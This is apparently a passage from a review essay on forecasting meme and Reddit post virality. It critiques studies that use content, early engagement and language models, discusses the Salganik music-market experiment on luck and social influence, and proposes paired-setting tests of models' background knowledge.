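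To define virality, Dogan and colleagues adjusted each post's final figures for the size of its forum and added them up, weighting votes at 1.0, comments at 0.45, and the fastest rate at which the post gained engagement at 0.14. A clustering program then divided the totals into two groups, and 4.73% of the memes used for training fell in the upper one. The researchers present this as an alternative to arbitrary thresholds, but they acknowledge that one still influenced the result, because the weights came from a model trained to predict the top 5% of posts.

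They trained their models on memes posted up to May 15 and tested them on later ones, as a real forecaster would have to. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, performed best. Its PR AUC was 0.43 with 30 minutes of data, 0.65 with two hours and 0.80 with seven. The table shows its results at two hours with different kinds of information.

| Information | PR AUC | ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
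| Picture | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Text | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Picture, text and context | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Author and forum | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| All of the above | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Timing and early engagement | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Everything | 0.65 | 0.95 |

A PR AUC of 0.13 is not much better than the roughly 0.05 expected from guessing. Timing and early engagement alone scored four times as high as the meme's content. At 30 minutes, author and forum accounted for about 60% of the model's reliance on its inputs, and timing and engagement for 18%. By seven hours, author and forum had fallen to 28%, while timing and engagement had risen to 58%. The picture always accounted for less than 3%.

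The contrast is real but probably exaggerated. The final vote count, which largely determines whether a meme counts as viral, includes the votes from the first two hours. A meme could already have passed the threshold by then, in which case predicting its success would only require reading the total. Forecasting only the votes that arrive after the observation period would be a stricter test.

The category for author and forum also includes whether Reddit had moved the post from its "New" list to its "Hot" list, which depends on early votes. It includes the forum's size too, and dividing votes by subscribers makes it easier for posts in small forums to count as viral. The score of 0.35 therefore doesn't show how much a model could predict from only who posted a meme and where.

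Dogan and colleagues conclude that content is a weak predictor "no matter how sophisticated the extraction", but their experiments don't support so broad a claim. Google's Gemini labelled each meme's objects, tone, template, topic and likely audience, and XGBoost made its forecast from these labels, which don't record what the joke is. The models that took the memes themselves as input were older and simpler, and one was an English version of BERT. No model had to explain the meme and then predict how a particular forum would receive it. Adding even these crude labels to the information on author and forum raised the PR AUC from 0.35 to 0.43, so content may matter more once a model has information about the audience.

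### What successful memes have in common

Earlier studies looked for the features of successful memes, using models that are now outdated. Ling and colleagues had six people annotate 50 memes from the 1,000 most common groups of similar images on the 4chan board and 50 from the 1,000 least common. A facial expression was the focus of 84% of the viral memes and 38% of the others. Close-ups were also more common among the viral memes, 94% of which had fewer than 15 words. A model that used such features reached a ROC AUC of 0.866.

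This is much higher than Barnes and colleagues' 0.68, probably in part because Ling and colleagues left out the roughly 95% of image groups in between. They also report that a model trained on the 4chan memes classified 19 of the 20 most popular memes on Twitter and Reddit as viral. That test contained no unpopular memes, so a program that labelled every meme viral would have got all 20 right.

They also expected memes that require background knowledge to spread less, because fewer people would understand them. They found no such effect, but with only 100 memes they could easily have missed one. Dogan and colleagues found that memes aimed at particular fandoms were more likely to go viral than those for a general audience. However, one of the largest forums in their data was r/formuladank, for jokes about Formula One, where nearly everyone has the background knowledge. A reference that outsiders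 find obscure may therefore not limit a meme's spread within its own forum.

Other findings conflict. Barnes and colleagues, like Ling and colleagues, found that memes with less text did better, whereas Dogan and colleagues associate longer captions with success. Emotional faces helped on 4chan, but emotionally neutral text did best on Reddit. The studies differ in forum, year and measure of success, so a model that had learned which features predicted success in one study could do badly on another's memes even if it interpreted both sets equally well.

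### Adding what people are reading about

Some of a meme's appeal comes from the news. Barnes and colleagues collected their memes in one week of March 2020, when pandemic restrictions were beginning. Words for Covid-19 appeared in 23% of the viral memes and 17% of the rest. A topic that helps a meme spread could presumably bore people a month later.

Somvanshi and colleagues tried to capture this with Wikipedia. They used 788,873 posts from 2021 to 2023, taken from ten Reddit forums on subjects such as news, finance and films. The model received only the text of each post, plus up to 512 titles of Wikipedia articles whose daily readership had at least doubled at some point in the previous week. It could give more weight to the articles closest in meaning to the post.

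The trends helped very little. Predictions from the text, forum and time of day or week had a PR AUC of 0.343, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. Adding the year raised this to 0.355, and adding the trends as well raised it to 0.358, but the margins of error for those last two versions overlap. The year probably helps because voting habits changed while the threshold for each forum stayed the same, rather than because it provides information about the news.

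The researchers also assigned posts to training and testing at random, so the model trained on posts from the same weeks as the test posts. They say this is not a forecast. The model did best on r/technology (0.449) and worst on r/gaming (0.238). Posts that spread through a community's own humour were among the successes it had the most trouble identifying. Wikipedia readership is a poor guide to in-jokes, so the result doesn't show whether better knowledge of meme trends would help more.

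### Asking language models

In *Reddit-V*, El-amrany, Brust and colleagues (2025) asked eight small language models to predict whether Reddit posts were viral, without training them for the task. The dataset has 27,587 posts with images, and 12.7% are viral, meaning they are in the top 20% for both votes and comments. The prompt gave the title, forum, date and some figures, and the models answered "viral" or "non-viral".

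The best of them, CodeLLaMA 7B, had a "balanced F1" score of 0.399, and two others had 0.333. El-amrany and colleagues don't define the measure. If it gives both classes equal weight, a program that always gives the same answer would get 0.333 and a coin flip about 0.5. Some of the models may therefore have repeated one answer almost every time. Two models that they trained on the posts and images, CLIP and IDEFICS, did better, with 0.475 and 0.436, but would still have lost to the coin. (The abstract has IDEFICS ahead of CLIP, so one of the two versions must be wrong.)

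The researchers conclude that the images are essential, but the better models had both images and training, and the study included no trained model without images to separate the two effects. The untrained models' failures are also weak evidence about background knowledge, because their prompt was text only and they could not recognise a meme from its picture. The prompt did include the votes from the first hour, but as the researchers point out, a model cannot determine whether 50 votes is a lot for that forum. A few examples from each forum might have helped more than any knowledge of memes.

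In *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors*, Kayal, Mettes and colleagues (2025) found that examples helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet tell global YouTube hits from local ones based on written summaries of the videos. With a plain prompt, the model was 62.5% accurate, compared with about 54% for always choosing "global". Accuracy rose to 82% when the prompt included similar videos as examples and instructions to propose reasons for their success. Adding a trained model's forecast raised it to 85.5%.

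This is good evidence that a language model can use content to judge a video's appeal, but the task was easier than forecasting. Every video had already reached a trending list, and the two groups were extremes, in the top or bottom quarter for both views and number of countries. The videos also trended between February 2021 and March 2023, before Anthropic released the model, so its training data may have included text about some of the hits. The model still had trouble with comedy and very local videos, which are the most like memes.

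### The same songs in eight worlds

Even a model with perfect knowledge of a meme and its audience couldn't forecast every success. The best evidence comes from a 2006 music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

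All eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of audience. If a song's success came only from its appeal, it should have done about equally well in each. The researchers measured appeal by counting downloads among people who couldn't see anyone else's choices. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

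When people could see what others had chosen, popular songs became more popular, and it was harder to predict which songs would become popular. Both effects grew when the website listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, the website showed false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

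The experiment used unknown songs rather than memes, but Reddit also shows people what others have voted for and ranks posts partly by votes. Its users have run a rough version of the experiment by posting the same things repeatedly. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) cites Gilbert's finding that more than half of Reddit's popular images had been submitted before, usually a few times, and had received little notice. A forecaster who predicted success for such an image on its first submission would have been marked wrong, despite having judged the image well.

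This also helps explain why early votes are so informative. They reflect both a meme's appeal and luck that has already occurred, such as who happened to be online when it appeared. A model that uses them can forecast well without interpreting the meme. A wrong forecast from the meme alone could mean that the model missed the reference, misjudged the forum, lacked the relevant news (as with any event after its training cutoff), or was unlucky.

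### Holding the meme fixed

A fairer test would compare the same meme in two settings. Some studies do something similar with titles. *Judging a book by its cover* (2021) predicts how much a title adds to a Reddit post's popularity when the post's content stays the same. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) has models, including GPT-4o, choose the more popular of two posts from their titles, after controlling for timing and for the video they share.

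Keeping the image and title the same while varying the forum or the date is a more useful test of background knowledge. The joke about the stack and the heap should do better in a programming forum than in one about tidying. Nyan Cat should probably have done better on January 1, 2026, the day of the "Great Meme Reset", than a month earlier. The tester would give the model the post and the two settings, without votes, comments or the author's name, and ask in which setting the post did better. Success should be measured by the post's rank among others in the same forum that week, because raw votes mostly reflect the size of the forum.

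Testers could draw real cases from reposts. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) describes a study by Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec of images that users resubmitted about 7.9 times each. An image tended to do worse when reposted if it had already done well or had appeared in the same forum before. The tester should therefore include cases in which each setting came first.

Each comparison also needs several posts per setting, to average out some of the luck. Suppose a meme does better in the programming forum in 70% of comparisons between single posts. Even a perfect forecaster would then be right only 70% of the time, so a model with 65% accuracy would be close to the limit. A test would also need about 200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a true accuracy of 60% from guessing.

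The tester can check whether missing knowledge caused the errors by adding notes on the meme and the forums, as in tests of explanation, and repeating the forecast. For example, a note about the Great Meme Reset should change a forecast about Nyan Cat. If such notes improve forecasts across many pairs, the model probably lacked the knowledge. If the notes add nothing new and its forecasts are still no better than guessing, the model may be bad at predicting how audiences react, or the outcomes may be mostly luck. Estimating a perfect forecaster's success rate from the repeated posts would help to distinguish these explanations.

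### Explaining a success afterwards

Explaining why something spread is a different task from predicting that it will, because the outcome is already given. Some of AVMeme Exam's questions on humour and popularity require this kind of explanation. They can test whether a model has learned a meme's history, but not whether it could have predicted the meme's success. Salganik and colleagues point out that social influence makes people's tastes look more alike than they are, so success seems predictable in retrospect.

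The one popular Reddit meme that Ling and colleagues' model missed shows how easy it is to explain a meme's success or failure after the fact. It is a fake trading card, with small text and no emotional face, based on "The Game", an old joke in which anyone who thinks of The Game loses it. Ling and colleagues reasonably suggest that the model missed the card because of this "meta" joke. But if the card had failed, its small text and reliance on an old in-joke would have seemed an equally good explanation for the failure.

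Kayal and colleagues found that people rated the quality of Claude's explanations of its forecasts above 4 out of 5, but warn that the explanations may be rationalisations rather than the real basis for the forecasts. To check how much such explanations depend on the outcome, a tester could tell the model in one conversation that a meme succeeded and in another that the same meme failed, and ask it to explain why each time. If the model explains both outcomes with equal confidence, a convincing explanation of the real outcome is no evidence that the model could have predicted it.
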